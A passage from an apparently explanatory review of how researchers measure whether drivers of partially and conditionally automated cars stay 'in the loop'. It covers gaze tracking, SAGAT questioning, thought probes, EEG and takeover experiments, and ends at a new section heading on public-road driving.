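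Louw and Merat lifted the fog and sounded an alert that the automation had become uncertain. Over the next three seconds, gaze dispersion did not differ between the groups, or between automated and manual driving. They conclude that the drivers' visual attention recovered quickly, but where people look after an alert does not show how much they have understood. In a related analysis of driving performance, the most collisions followed the clear view and the plain grey screen, the two conditions with the most dispersed gaze. Louw and Merat add that their use of fog probably led them to underestimate the effects of being out of the loop, because in normal driving people choose to disengage.

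Fog blocks drivers' view without giving them a mental task. Louw (2016) describes an experiment with 75 drivers that added the opposite case, a clear road and an "n-back" task, which requires remembering items from earlier in a sequence. This condition helps researchers find out whether a gaze measure responds to mental distraction or only to where drivers have to look.

Even a driver who is supervising the automation has reason to look at the road differently than in manual driving. In manual driving, the eyes typically move about 0.8 seconds before the hands turn the wheel, because the driver uses what she sees to steer. When the car steers, she no longer needs those glances. *Study and modeling of visual strategies in autonomous driving situations*, Damien Schnebelen's doctoral thesis, reports that drivers looked less at the road immediately in front of them in both of its experiments.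 Their gaze moved further ahead when they had to supervise continuously on winding country roads, and to irrelevant areas when they had to supervise only part of the time on a motorway. The drivers on country roads could have been anticipating bends better than manual drivers do, while those on the motorway were giving up part of the task.

Recent work treats changes of driving mode as separate phases. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that drivers shifted their gaze to the surroundings more often during handovers and takeovers. Averaging those moments with steady automated driving could make a driver appear to have watched the road throughout.

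A more accurate eye tracker would remove only some of these ambiguities. The tracker in one of Schnebelen's studies was accurate to 1.2° on the central screen. At 100 metres, that is an error of about two metres, enough to confuse one car with the car in the next lane. A perfect tracker would show which car the driver was looking at, but not whether the driver expected it to pull out.

### Asking the driver

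Asking a driver questions is the most direct way to find out what she understands. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does this by freezing a simulation at moments the driver cannot predict. The screens go blank, she answers questions about the situation, and the researcher compares her answers with the simulator's record.

The questions can follow the three stages of situation awareness. A researcher might ask a supervising driver whether there is a vehicle to her left (perception), whether the car behind is catching up (comprehension), and whether the van ahead is about to leave its lane (projection). Since the working group counts the automation as part of the driving situation, the researcher should also ask whether the steering feature is still on and what it is likely to do at the roadworks ahead.

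SAGAT can distinguish between two drivers who look at the same van but understand different things about it. However, a driver who guesses the answers to eight yes-or-no questions has a 36 per cent chance of getting at least five right, so five correct answers from one freeze are weak evidence that she was monitoring.

Freezing the drive interrupts the activity that the researcher wants to observe. After the first freeze, the driver knows what kind of question to expect and may watch for the answers, so she supervises better than she otherwise would. She may also forget something before she reaches the question about it. Researchers can reduce anticipation by freezing only once or twice per person, but they then learn about only one or two moments in the drive. On a public road they cannot freeze the traffic, and questioning the driver while the car is moving takes up attention she may need.

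With thought probes, drivers hear a tone and report whether their mind was on driving or somewhere else. Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, used them in a manual motorway drive that was meant to be dull. On each of five days, participants drove for 20 minutes, did a mentally tiring task, and then drove the same road in the opposite direction for 20 minutes. Participants reported frequent mind wandering, and its frequency did not change significantly over the days.

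In a thought probe, a tone prompts the driver to report what she was thinking about. This can detect mind wandering that a gaze measure can miss, such as when she stares at the road while thinking about a message. But the tone tends to end the mind wandering by drawing her attention back. Frequent probes may also make her monitor her own thoughts. If the researcher asks only at the end of the drive, she may have forgotten how often her mind wandered.

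A driver who admits to mind wandering is not necessarily out of the loop, since a practised driver may monitor without deliberate effort. Thought probes record mind wandering, a likely cause of poor monitoring, and researchers should compare the responses with what the driver knew about the driving situation.

Several teams have tried to detect mind wandering without asking drivers about it. Zhang and Kumada (2018), in *Automatic detection of mind wandering in a simulated driving task*, had 40 people follow another car and report their state whenever a tone sounded, then trained computer models to predict the reports from how they drove. They found it difficult to build a model that worked for people it had not been trained on, though models fitted to one person worked for some of the participants. This is a good reason to compare each driver with herself. The signals they used would be of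 little use under automation, because the car would be doing the driving.

### Heart and brain

Researchers can record physiological measures continuously without questioning the driver. Carsten and colleagues recorded heart rate as a sign of effort and found that it fell as automation increased. The drop between the first and second drives was larger for drivers with lane keeping than for those with cruise control. This agrees with the gaze results, though the drivers may also have relaxed as they drove the same road a second and third time.

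A lower heart rate suggests that driving has become easier, which is one purpose of the automation, but it does not show that the driver has stopped monitoring. A driver can be on the loop with little effort, and a driver who is arguing on the phone may have a high heart rate while being unaware of the traffic. Heart rate is therefore better used as a supplementary measure to help explain a change in monitoring than as the basis for classifying a driver as on the loop or out of the loop.

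Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, comes closer to measuring attention itself. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2021), in *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, tested it on 18 people who supervised an automated drone for 55 minutes as it flew around obstacles. The autopilot made only two errors in 70 groups of obstacles, so the supervisors had little to do. They also pressed a key when they heard occasional beeps. About every two minutes, they answered a question on a second screen about whether their attention had been on the task, on something related to it, on something unrelated, or on an outside distraction.

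When people reported thoughts unrelated to the task, an early brain response to the beeps was weaker, and alpha waves were stronger towards the back of the head, where the brain processes vision. Alpha waves are a slow rhythm that tends to strengthen when a brain area is less engaged. Gouraud and colleagues interpret these results as a partial decoupling from the outside world. Thoughts about the task, such as worrying about one's performance, did not have the same effect. "Mind wandering" therefore covers states that may differ in how much they interfere with monitoring, and a probe with only the options "focused" and "wandering" would not distinguish them.

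The experiment also shows the practical difficulties of using EEG. The researchers discarded the data from three of the 18 participants. One had not fully understood the difference between related and unrelated thoughts, one reported an outside distraction at half the probes, and one tapped a foot, clenched the jaw and moved both arms too much for a clean recording. Drivers move their heads and arms constantly, the electrodes remind them that they are being observed, and the beeps give them another task. EEG is useful for studying attention in a laboratory, but for now it would be difficult to use as the main measure in a study of ordinary driving.

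### Estimating the driver's state from gaze

In *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* (2021), Schnebelen, Camilo Charron and Franck Mars tried to find out which features of gaze carry the most information. The usual procedure is to switch on the automation and measure how gaze changes, but they used gaze to estimate whether the automation had been on.

Twelve people with an average age of 21 each drove for 18 minutes on a simulated French motorway, once manually and once with a Level 3 feature. They had no other task. In the training session, "manual" driving included cruise control, so the comparison may be closer to Level 1 versus Level 3. The researchers divided everything the drivers could look at into 13 areas, including the road centre, the three mirrors, the dashboard, the automation display and a category for everything else. They analysed the 17 minutes before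 a critical event in the automated drive.

The drivers looked at the road centre 67 per cent of the time in manual driving and 41 per cent in automated driving. They looked at every other area more under automation, though none of those differences was statistically significant on its own. The time spent looking at "everything else" rose from 1.5 to 8 per cent, so some drivers disengaged even without a phone or a film.

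For each drive, the team calculated the percentage of time spent on each of the 13 areas and the probability of every move between them, including staying in the same area. This gave 13 + 13 × 13 = 182 indicators per drive, but there were only 24 drives. Ordinary regression cannot handle such data, because many different sets of weights would fit the 24 drives perfectly and most would predict a new drive poorly. The indicators also overlap, since the percentages for 12 areas determine the percentage for the thirteenth.

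Partial least squares regression gets around this by first combining the indicators into a few weighted sums. It chooses sums that vary strongly together with the outcome, and then predicts the outcome from them. The team also removed indicators that added little. The final model can be written as

score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is an indicator on a standardised scale and each *b* is its weight. The team set manual driving at 1 and automated driving at −1, and classified a drive by whether its score was above or below zero. In the model based on time alone, for example, looking at the road centre had a weight of 0.257 and looking at the central mirror −0.203. A driver one standard deviation above average on both would get 0.054 from the two together, so her other glances would largely decide the result.

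To test the models, the researchers left out one case at a time and predicted it from the others.

| What the model used | Indicators kept | Mean squared error | Drives misclassified, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent road centre | 1 | 0.42 | 3 |
| Time on each area | 7 | About 0.21 | 0 |
| Moves between areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Time and moves | 39 | 0.02 | 0 |

Percent road centre had a much lower error than a model that always gave a score of zero, which would have an error of 1, but it misclassified one drive in eight. Using the time drivers spent looking at each of the areas removed those misclassifications, although four drives remained close to the dividing line. Gaze moves between areas separated manual from automated driving far more clearly. During manual driving, drivers kept looking back to the road centre from wherever they had looked. Under automation, they more often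 kept looking at the automation display or moved their gaze from the road to the central mirror.

These results are impressive for 24 drives, but they come from 12 mostly young people on one simulated road. The errors would look too small if the test left out one drive rather than one person, because the model would have been trained on the same driver's other drive. They would also look too small if the researchers chose the 39 indicators using all the drives before testing the model. Each prediction used 17 minutes of gaze data, but researchers studying whether drivers are out of the loop need to know what a driver was doing during a particular half-minute.

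The model also estimates something that the car already records. Schnebelen and his colleagues acknowledge this and present the work as a way of finding informative indicators.

A year earlier, in *Estimating the out-of-the-loop phenomenon from visual strategies during highly automated driving*, the team had tried to estimate whether drivers were still monitoring under automation. They used the same 13 areas, two kinds of indicator and form of regression on 18 minutes of automated driving, this time to predict how much the drivers said their minds had wandered. The models distinguished proper supervision from extensive mind wandering and identified gaze patterns associated with good monitoring.

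This is closer to what the working group's definition requires, but it has the weaknesses of self-report. If a driver underestimates how much her mind wandered, the model is trained to treat her gaze as that of a good supervisor. It may also be wrong about a driver who monitors well while partly thinking about something else. To estimate monitoring as the working group defined it, researchers would have to train such a model on measures of what drivers understood, such as SAGAT answers, and test it on people whose data were not used to build it.

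### Setting up a study

*Road vehicles* (ISO/TR 21959-1, 2020) introduces common concepts for describing the performance and state of drivers at Levels 1 to 3, whether in simulators, on test tracks or on public roads. ISO describes the contents as informative rather than normative. The document can give research teams a shared vocabulary, but it does not require a particular measure or threshold, so each team still has to justify its own.

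The following procedure is one way to measure control and monitoring while the automation is on, using a simulator study of a hands-off Level 2 feature on a motorway as an example.

1. **State the design intent.** The team writes down what the feature does and what the driver must do, and gives participants the same instructions. Here, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver has to watch the road and the feature throughout. Carsten and colleagues' instructions, which combined complete reliability, a DVD and due care, would make it hard to say which drivers were neglecting their task.

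2. **Fix the required monitoring.** Before anyone drives, the team lists what the driver has to check and where, using the logic of minimum required attention. She might have to look at the mirrors before a lane change, at a slip road when traffic is joining, and at the automation display when the lane markings end. Such a list depends on the surroundings, which few researchers have considered. Among 56 earlier reviews of driver monitoring, Halin and colleagues found only six that took indicators of the environment into account.

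3. **Choose one main indicator for each part.** For physical control, the team could use the record of the feature's state, with steering torque to detect interventions. For monitoring, it could use the share of required checks that the driver makes in time. Heart rate or thought probes may help to explain the results, but the team should not promote them to the main indicator afterwards because they happen to give a clearer answer.

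4. **Record a manual baseline.** Each participant drives the same road by hand, and half do so before the automated drive and half after it. The baseline shows how often she normally makes each check. It should not become a target for percent road centre, because Schnebelen's drivers spent 67 per cent of their time on the road centre partly in order to steer. Measured against that figure, an attentive supervisor could look inattentive. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* raises a related problem: comparisons usually change both the need to steer and the path the car takes, so the drivers also see different things. Its experiment kept the visual conditions matched. Another team could approach this by having the automation follow a path recorded during manual driving.

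5. **Set the thresholds in advance.** The team might require a driver to make at least 80 per cent of the listed checks in time, and allow her to look away from the road for no longer than she did in 95 per cent of her manual glances. It also needs a common limit for everyone, since a driver with bad habits would otherwise set herself an easy standard. The team should repeat the analysis with slightly different thresholds to see whether its conclusions survive.

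6. **Classify each time window.** The team divides the drive into, say, 30-second windows and labels each one in, on or out of the loop, or uncertain if the camera lost her eyes for too long. Changes of mode get windows of their own. Rare checks belong to events rather than to the clock. In Schnebelen's manual drives, the average driver spent about 1.4 seconds of 17 minutes on the left mirror, so most windows would contain no glance at it even if she used it whenever she needed to.

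7. **Validate against awareness probes.** In some windows, the team freezes the simulator and asks what the driver knows. It then compares the answers with the labels, without using the answers to adjust the thresholds for the same people.

Suppose 40 drivers face five freezes each. The team uses the gaze rule to label all 200 windows, and has decided beforehand how many correct answers count as being aware.

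| Label from gaze | Aware | Unaware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the loop | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Out of the loop | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 135 | 65 | 200 |

The label agrees with the answers in 155 windows, or 78 per cent. However, the rule found only 35 of the 65 cases in which the driver was unaware, or 54 per cent. Most of the windows it labelled out of the loop were labelled correctly, but in one in five of those it labelled on the loop, the driver did not know what was happening around them. The team could reasonably use this rule to identify clear lapses, but should not report the other 150 windows as evidence that the drivers were monitoring.

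## What takeover tests show about being out of the loop

In a study like this, the researchers decide what state a driver is in before anything goes wrong. In most research on automated driving, researchers instead let the car drive for a while, put an obstacle in its path, and record how well the driver copes. Merat and colleagues note that most measures in use by 2018 were of this kind, such as when drivers put their hands back on the wheel, how hard they steered, and whether they avoided a collision.

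### How a takeover test works

In a typical test, a participant sits in a simulator while the car drives itself along a motorway behind another vehicle for between a few seconds and half an hour. The vehicle ahead then swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary car, and the participant has to brake or steer round it. The researchers also need people who meet the same obstacle while driving by hand, so that they can tell whether the automation made a difference.

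Tests differ in how the driver learns that she must take over. A Level 3 car gives a takeover request, but a supervised system may give no signal. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, distinguish two reasons for this. The system may have reached a limitation declared in the manual, such as being unable to detect an object in the lane, or it may have failed silently. A driver can prepare for a limitation she has read about, but she can catch a silent failure only by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), a simulator study of a malfunctioning system, concluded that people are generally unsuited to that kind of checking.

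Researchers usually report three measures. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the moment the hazard appears if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate action. Time to collision is the time left before impact if speeds and directions stay the same, calculated by dividing the gap to the obstacle by the closing speed. Takeover quality is how well the driver then handles the hazard: how sharply she brakes or swerves, how close she comes to the obstacle, whether she checks for other traffic, and whether she crashes.

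Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, and a lorry is standing in its lane 200 metres ahead. The time to collision is 200 ÷ 33.3, or 6 seconds. (If the lorry were moving at 80 km/h, the closing speed would be 40 km/h and the time to collision 18 seconds.) A driver who starts to brake after 2.5 seconds has 117 metres left and can stop in time by decelerating steadily at 4.8 m/s², which is firm but manageable. If she starts after 4 seconds, she has 67 metres left and needs 8.3 m/s², which is close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road.

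A shorter takeover time is not always better. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves without checking her mirror may hit a motorcyclist. A driver may also be slow because she has time to spare. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) cites a review in which drivers who were not under time pressure took between 2.1 and 3.5 seconds longer to resume control, depending on what else they were doing.

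### Looking away and letting go

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, tested 32 BMW employees in a simulator. The researchers told them the automation was flawless and they did not need to monitor it unless a takeover request sounded. While the car drove at 120 km/h, the participants worked on a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed an accident, and the system sounded a takeover request. Half the participants had 5 seconds before reaching the crashed vehicles and half had 7. A separate group drove the same road manually and met the same accident without a warning tone.

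| | 5 s, automated | 5 s, manual | 7 s, automated | 7 s, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Average time to first braking | 2.06 s | – | 3.10 s | – |
| Average peak acceleration | 6.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration here combines braking and turning, so it measures how violent the manoeuvre was. It was two to three times as high for drivers taking over from automation as for those who had been driving by hand. Some drivers in the 5-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder, and most of those who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first.

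With 7 seconds instead of 5, the drivers who braked started about a second later, so only about half the extra time was left for the manoeuvre. Gold and colleagues point out that the automated group with 7 seconds had more time left after reacting than the manual group with 5 seconds, but still manoeuvred more violently. Lack of time therefore cannot fully explain the more violent manoeuvres.

The researchers also used eye tracking to exclude four automated drivers whose attention the accident had drawn, instead of assuming that everyone had been looking at the task. The manual comparison is much weaker. One of the five manual drivers in the 5-second condition changed lanes 3.7 seconds before the accident came into view, so the average reaction time of 1.23 seconds excludes that driver and comes from four people. The automated drivers had also stopped steering, looked away and taken up another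 task, so the experiment measures the combined effect of these changes but not the effect of each.

Louw, Merat and Jamson (2015), in *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, separated the effects of giving up control of the car from those of looking away from the road. Sixteen drivers aged 19 to 26 used a desktop simulator in three conditions, each lasting one minute. In one, they drove manually. In another, the car drove while they watched the road with their hands off the wheel and foot off the accelerator. In the third, the car drove while they read aloud from a tablet. Then the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds away, and they had to change lanes. The experiment predates the working group's definition, but its conditions correspond closely to being in, on and out of the loop.

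Drivers first turned the wheel significantly later in both automated conditions than in manual driving, and they steered harder. How hard they steered did not differ significantly between watching and reading. Nobody hit the stationary vehicle. Louw and colleagues concluded that whether the driver had been controlling the car mattered most, and that being out of the "cognitive control loop" might have a subtler effect.

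That conclusion needs some caution because each driver completed 13 trials, most ending with the same obstacle, and even drivers who were reading soon knew to expect it. A minute is also a short time to lose track of the traffic. But Louw's fog experiments, which used longer drives, also suggest that a view of the road is not enough, since drivers who had kept a clear view were among those who crashed most.

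### When a slow response defines the state

The working group wanted to distinguish being out of the loop (OOTL) from its effects, but it also wrote that drivers "can be assumed to be OOTL" if they respond worse to an impending collision than they do when driving manually.

Suppose a researcher tests 40 drivers, finds that 12 respond late, and labels those 12 out of the loop. She then reports that the out-of-the-loop drivers responded later than the others. This would be true whatever the drivers had been doing beforehand, because she sorted them by how late they responded, so it doesn't show whether losing track of the traffic delays people.

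Merat and colleagues partly guard against this in their next sentence, where they say that researchers must also consider monitoring to confirm whether a driver was on or out of the loop. If researchers do that, a late response is a reason to look more closely at what the driver was doing. But once they have measured monitoring, that measurement determines whether they classify the driver as on or out of the loop, and the late response adds nothing to the classification.

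Without that measurement, the inference can be wrong in both directions. Louw's watchers responded later than manual drivers, so the rule would class them as out of the loop, even though they had been watching the road as instructed. But a driver absorbed in a book may hear the alert, look up, see one stationary car on an otherwise empty road, and steer round it in good time. Her response would not show that she had been out of the loop until the alert.

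Using late responses to identify drivers who are out of the loop can produce large errors, even if being out of the loop does slow people down. In a hypothetical group of 100 supervising drivers, 30 have stopped monitoring. If 60 per cent of those 30 respond late, and 20 per cent of the other 70 do, perhaps because their hands were in their laps, then 18 late responses come from drivers who were out of the loop and 14 from drivers who were on the loop. A researcher who counts the late drivers as out of the loop will be wrong about 14 of the 32 and will miss 12 of the 30 who had stopped monitoring.

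A group comparison is also hard to apply to one person. Drivers may respond later on average with automation than without it, but if responding later than the manual average were enough to count as out of the loop, roughly half of attentive manual drivers would qualify. A stricter cut-off would misclassify fewer of them but would miss more of the drivers who had lost track of the traffic.

### Eyes on the object, hands on the wheel

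Drivers who looked at the hazard but did not act in time are the hardest case for the definition. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a Swedish test track. Pipkorn and colleagues later reanalysed the responses of 76 of these drivers and described the set-up in detail.

The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo while a safety driver in the back seat simulated very reliable automation. For 30 minutes they followed another car at up to 70 km/h. They had to supervise the system throughout, and the researchers had told them about its limitations, for example with objects in the lane. If drivers looked away too long or too often, the car displayed a reminder. Thirty of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got further reminders if they let go.

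At the end of the drive, a stationary object, either a car-shaped balloon or a garbage bag, lay in the lane. Drivers could first see it when it was about 206 metres, or 11 seconds, away. The car ahead then hid it again until about 60 metres remained, when that car suddenly changed lanes. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, so the driver had about three seconds to steer or brake.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, crashes were about as common with the hands-on requirement as without it, and drivers responded no sooner with it. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel. Drivers were surprised earlier by the larger object than by the garbage bag, but began to steer at about the same time for both.

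The drivers who crashed differed from the others more in what they expected than in where they were looking. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77 per cent said they had not realised that they needed to do anything or had realised it too late. All of them reported high trust that the automation would handle the situation. The researchers had told them otherwise, but they seem to have been influenced more by half an hour in which the car made no mistakes.

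The drivers gave these answers after the event, which is a weakness because those who had just hit the balloon car had some reason to say they thought their own car would brake. But the video recordings fit this explanation, since drivers who reported high trust generally responded later than the others, or not at all.

Whether these drivers were monitoring depends on how much understanding the definition requires. They perceived the object, and many of them presumably understood that it was stationary and in their path. Their error was in projection, as they expected the Volvo to slow down or steer round it. If monitoring includes understanding what the automation will do, as the working group's definition suggests, drivers who expected the car to avoid the object were out of the loop, even though they were looking at the object and some had their hands on the wheel.

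This is the better reading, since a supervisor who is wrong about what her own car is about to do cannot supervise it. But a driver with the same false belief might follow the traffic closely for half an hour before the belief makes any difference, and the definition does not specify whether she is on the loop or out of it during that time. One answer is that the false belief puts her out of the loop only when it leads her to make a wrong prediction about something relevant. She would then have been on the loop while the road was clear and out of it once the object appeared, even though her attention had not changed.

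Pipkorn and colleagues summarise an analysis of the drivers' behaviour over the preceding 30 minutes, which found three patterns associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road ahead too little, keeping the eyes fixed too narrowly on the road centre, and responding slowly to the reminders. The first applied to 70 per cent of those who crashed, so many of them had been monitoring poorly by any definition before the object appeared, even if they were looking straight at it at the end. A study that measured only the time spent looking at the road centre could also have counted a narrow gaze as good supervision.

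Researchers could test whether mistaken expectation puts a driver out of the loop by measuring expectations separately from crashes. They could stop some drives as the object comes into view and ask those participants what the car will do next. They could let the other participants continue and see whether the share who crash matches the share who answered wrongly.

All 76 participants in these two experiments used the automation, so the results do not show how many people would have hit the object while driving manually. They do show that a rule requiring hands on the wheel may do little to prevent this kind of error. Lee and her co-authors cite an experiment in which holding the wheel did help drivers react to silent failures. One possible reason for the difference is that holding the wheel lets a driver feel a steering fault but not an object 60 metres ahead.

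### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have measured more aspects of the takeover, but their implications for the out-of-the-loop state are easy to misread. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 57 people each took over nine times from a simulated Level 3 car. They could do other things while the car drove, and they were given memory tasks of varying difficulty. The car requested each takeover 7 seconds before it would reach an accident. After each takeover, participants rated their awareness of the situation and their "spare capacity", meaning how capable they felt minus how demanding they found the task.

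The researchers then built statistical models to predict each aspect of the 466 usable takeovers. They started with facts about the driver, such as age and driving style, and added measures of awareness or spare capacity to see how much the prediction error fell.

| What the model predicted | Fall in error from adding awareness | Fall in error from adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button that returns control | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
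| Time to look back at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Time to the first deliberate driving action | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| How risky the takeover felt | 13.0% | 25.9% |

Awareness helped to predict quick, reflex-like responses. Spare capacity was more useful for predicting when drivers took deliberate control and how risky they found it. "Takeover performance" therefore covers several things, and a driver's awareness may affect some much more than others.

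The measures do not fully separate the driver's state from its consequences, though. Drivers rated their awareness and capability after they had taken over, so a clumsy takeover may have lowered the ratings. Some of the gaze measures that Liang and colleagues used for spare capacity, such as how soon a driver first looked at a side mirror, describe the takeover itself. The models can show which measures are associated, but not that low awareness before the takeover made drivers slower.

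Azimi and colleagues tested how ready 38 drivers were to take over when either a pedestrian or a crashed car was in the way. Before the takeover request, the drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did an auditory memory task. With no other task, the manoeuvre took about 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed car. The conversation and the memory task changed these times by less than a second, so the kind of hazard affected manoeuvre time far more than what the driver had been doing.

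Distraction may still be harmful. The researchers started the clock at the driver's first action, so the result leaves out any delay between the request and that action. Neither task required drivers to take their eyes off the road, so many may have kept monitoring it. The finding is more useful as a warning against comparing takeover times from experiments with different hazards.

In Wang and colleagues' test of scented takeover reminders, 16 of the 33 usable trials ended in a collision, although the Level 3 users had been asked to do basic road monitoring and had no other task. With sound alone, drivers took an average of 3.8 seconds to respond. Nobody faced the same hazard while driving by hand, so the cause of the collisions is unclear. The drivers may have been sleepy after 20 monotonous minutes, they may have stopped monitoring, or the hazard may have been too difficult for almost anyone.

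Arabian and colleagues tested 48 people with a hands-on Level 2 system. After four seconds of automated driving, all the screens went grey for at least four more seconds. When the view returned, a stationary vehicle was three seconds ahead and a truck blocked one of the neighbouring lanes. Just before or at that moment, a voice said "left", "right" or "look". Drivers who heard a direction began steering after an average of 0.51 seconds if it pointed to the free lane and 0.55 seconds if it pointed to the truck. Those who heard "look" took 0.93 seconds. About 94 to 95 per cent of steering movements were in the correct direction after "left" or "right", compared with 86 per cent after "look".

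Although Level 2 drivers are supposed to supervise, these drivers could not monitor the road while the screens were grey. They were out of the loop by the working group's definition, yet most still steered in the correct direction within a second. They had practised the same situation many times, and the voice often came as much as 0.6 seconds before timing started, so nobody should expect such times on a real road. But the experiment illustrates that drivers can respond well after a period with no monitoring if they expect the hazard and know what to do.

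The definition treats the people in these experiments differently, since some had to watch the road and others were free to look away.

| Experiment | What drivers had to do before the hazard | Same hazard in manual driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | Free to look away; did a visual task | Yes, in a separate group |
| Louw and colleagues | Watched the road in one condition and read in another | Yes, by the same people |
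| Victor and colleagues (76 drivers) | Supervise throughout | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Free to look away; did memory tasks | No |
| Azimi and colleagues | No task, conversation or memory task; took over on request | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Level 3, but asked to monitor the road | No |
| Arabian and colleagues | Level 2, with the view blocked before each hazard | No |

A slow response raises a different question in each study, and averaging responses across the two would not answer either one. Gold's drivers were using the car as intended, so the question is whether 5 or 7 seconds is enough notice, whereas Victor's drivers had the job of supervising, so the question is why they did not step in.

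### Other reasons for a poor takeover

Wang and colleagues summarise earlier meta-analyses and simulator studies as showing that takeover performance depends on how much warning drivers get, the type of warning, what else they are doing, their state and the traffic, and that these factors interact. Several of these factors can make a takeover worse even if the driver has been monitoring properly.

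Posture is the simplest possible reason for a slow takeover. A driver with her hands in her lap has to move them to the wheel, and one with her feet tucked under the seat has to find the pedal. If this takes half a second, the car travels about 17 metres at 120 km/h. The watchers in Louw's study had their hands off the wheel and their foot off the accelerator, so some of their delay may have been the time they took to get back into position.

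The driver may also have lost her feel for the steering. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Navarro and others in which people had to avoid obstacles after either automatic steering or manual driving. With automatic steering, the drivers looked further ahead, but after taking over they strayed further sideways and left less time before a collision. A driver can therefore have a good view of what is coming and still steer badly for a few seconds. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in its title for the worse manual driving, delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance found in simulator studies. The term is useful because it names the effects without implying that lost awareness caused them.

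Trust can also make a driver wait, and sometimes waiting is the right choice. Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, took 36 people onto a test track in a car that simulated Level 3. A cardboard box appeared in the lane, and the car braked or swerved to avoid it without help. Only two people intervened, although around a third reached for the wheel. The others generally looked towards the box and let the car respond. If the researchers had recorded only who acted, these people would have looked much like Victor's drivers who never touched the wheel, but unlike those drivers, they were right to expect the car to avoid the obstacle.

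A sleepy driver may stop following the traffic, in which case fatigue impairs the takeover partly by putting her out of the loop. She may also follow the traffic well enough but take longer to decide and move. Long, dull drives make both more likely. An absorbing task does not always make the takeover feel harder. Azimi's participants, for example, rated the takeover as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after no task.

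Finally, the warning may be too short, or come later than the cues a manual driver would have had. A manual driver may have noticed brake lights or a gap in the traffic well before the experiment starts timing. If a driver who is reading gets 3 seconds' notice of a hazard that a manual driver could have anticipated 10 seconds ahead, the comparison mixes the effect of looking away with the effect of a late alert. A warning also takes time to understand. In a survey of accident analysts described in the forensic study, 86 per cent thought that drivers would need extra reaction time when the starting point was a warning message.

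### What a test has to control

To attribute a poor takeover to the out-of-the-loop state, researchers have to compare drivers who differ in whether they were monitoring and in as little else as possible. They can do this by changing one thing at a time. Suppose that the same people meet equivalent hazards in four conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Average time to first steering action |
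|---|---|
| Driving by hand, watching the road | 1.4 s |
| Automation steering, hands resting on the wheel, watching the road | 1.6 s |
| Automation steering, hands in lap, watching the road | 2.0 s |
| Automation steering, hands in lap, reading | 2.7 s |

The last condition added a delay of 1.3 seconds compared with the first. The intermediate conditions suggest that 0.2 seconds of this came from no longer steering, 0.4 from posture, and 0.7 from reading. Only reading clearly moves the driver from being on the loop to being out of it, so a researcher who compared only the first and last conditions might attribute too much of the delay to being out of the loop. The 0.7 seconds also includes the time needed to put down the book, which the researchers could estimate by having some drivers hold a closed book while they watched the road.

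Takeover tests also have to measure monitoring before the hazard appears, using both gaze and questions about the traffic and the car, because instructions do not guarantee that people watch. The time to collision and the warning should be the same in every condition, so if drivers using automation hear a tone, manual drivers should hear one too. Each participant should face only one or two critical hazards, or have many harmless runs between them, so that nobody learns to expect an obstacle whenever the car ahead changes lanes. Participants should rate their sleepiness and trust before the hazard, because a crash is likely to change both.

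Such an experiment could also produce evidence against the concept. If drivers who were measured as unaware of the traffic took over as well as those who were aware of it, being out of the loop would not have impaired their response to that hazard. A researcher who infers whether drivers were out of the loop from how well they took over can never get that result.

### The evidence since 2018

Merat and colleagues begin their paper by saying that people commonly suggest, but "currently without concrete evidence", that more automation reduces drivers' involvement and so can compromise their ability to respond in an emergency. That assessment of the evidence seems too cautious even for 2018. Gold and colleagues had found in 2013 that drivers manoeuvred more harshly after automation, and Louw and Merat had reported in 2015 that they steered later.

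Later work has added concrete evidence that automation can make drivers respond later or more roughly. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 simulator study, the same people reacted later to developing hazards with a hands-off Level 2 system than when they drove by hand. The Swedish test-track experiments lacked a manual comparison, but they used a real car and showed that supervision can fail even when a driver is looking at the danger.

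There is much less evidence that drivers respond badly *because* they are out of the loop in the working group's sense. Louw's experiment came closest to comparing all three states, but it tested only sixteen young drivers, who had a minute of automation at a time. Letting go of the controls affected them more clearly than looking away did. Most of the newer tests measure the takeover in much greater detail but do not include manual driving, or do not establish what the drivers understood before the hazard appeared. If the group's remark is about that cause, it still largely holds. Nearly all of these drivers also knew they were in an experiment and had good reason to expect that something would happen, which is rarely true of drivers on ordinary trips.

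## Supervised driving on public roads: behaviour, crashes and driver monitoring

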